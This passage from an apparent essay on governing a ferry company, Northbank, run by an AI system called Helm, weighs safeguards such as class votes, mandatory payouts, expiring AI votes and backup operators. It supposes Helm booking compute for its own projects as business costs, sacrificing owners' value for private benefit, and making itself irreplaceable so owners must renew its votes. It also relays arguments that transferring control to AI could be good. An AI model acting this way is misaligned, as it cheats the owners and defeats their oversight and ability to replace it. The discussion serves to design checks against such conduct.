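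Others question whether a transfer of control would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an AI system with the right aims could make better decisions than selfish and often incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. In the formula, this is the case in which w is close to 1, and the owners would have little to fear. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could know in advance that w is close to 1. A reply posted under *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares AI systems to children, who may deserve to inherit control from their parents. On that view, computing power that Helm spends on itself is not necessarily wasted, though Northbank's owners still lose the money.

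### Safeguards from the corporate record

The simplest way to increase a small α would be for Northbank to pay Helm in shares, which both AI-rights proposals would allow. This would work only if Helm valued what the dividends could buy, and it would be expensive. Even with a 10 percent stake, Helm would still sacrifice up to $9 of Northbank's value for each dollar of private benefit.

Human owners could instead keep a separate class vote on the decisions most likely to hurt them, such as new share issues, contracts with other companies that Helm runs and changes to the charter. To restrain wasteful investment too, the class would need the power to dismiss the directors or Helm itself. Goldstein and Salib describe a political version of this safeguard, based on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. An elite that promises to share its wealth may break the promise when the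 threat of revolution passes, but if it grants people the right to vote, it cannot easily take that right back. Likewise, Helm's promise of future dividends would be worth more if the owners could vote Helm out for breaking it.

A class vote needs voters who can understand the proposal and have no reason to support a bad one. Korea's pension fund had the votes to stop the Samsung merger, but the government interfered with its decision. If human shareholders all took advice from copies of Helm, their vote would add no independent check. The owners would also have to write the class vote into the charter before they gave up their other votes, because Helm would have little reason to agree to it later.

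A compulsory payout would limit how much profit Helm could keep. Suppose Northbank had to distribute half its profit every year. With revenue of $1 million and costs of $600,000, it would pay $200,000. But if Helm bought another $300,000 of computing power for its own projects and recorded it as a business cost, the payout would fall to $50,000. The rule therefore needs an independent auditor who can tell which costs serve the business. Owners could avoid that problem by claiming a fifth of revenue, which would be $200,000 in either case, but this could bankrupt the company in a bad year.

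Helm's votes could also expire on a fixed date unless the human owners renewed them. Time limits have ended founders' extra votes more reliably than other sunset clauses. Regular renewal would give a system without shares something to lose. If Helm valued control at $100,000 a year, it would have reason to avoid taking a $30,000 benefit that was likely to make the owners refuse renewal. It would have less reason to hold back if it expected them to refuse anyway, so the owners would need to watch it most closely just before each renewal date.

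An expiry date on Helm's votes is useful only if the owners can replace Helm. After ten years under Helm, Northbank might have no employees who knew how to run the ferries and no software that worked without Helm. The owners would then have to renew Helm's votes however badly it had treated them. To avoid this, they would need a second system or a human team ready to take over, and control of the computers and bank accounts on the day the votes expired.

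Limits on the number of layers in a pyramid would keep profits and human votes closer to the companies that earn the money. Israel's limit counted only companies with publicly traded shares or bonds, but an AI system could set up private companies quickly and cheaply, so a limit on its layers would have to cover those too. The limit would also need a public record of which system makes each company's decisions, because the same AI could control two companies with different owners and no shares in common.
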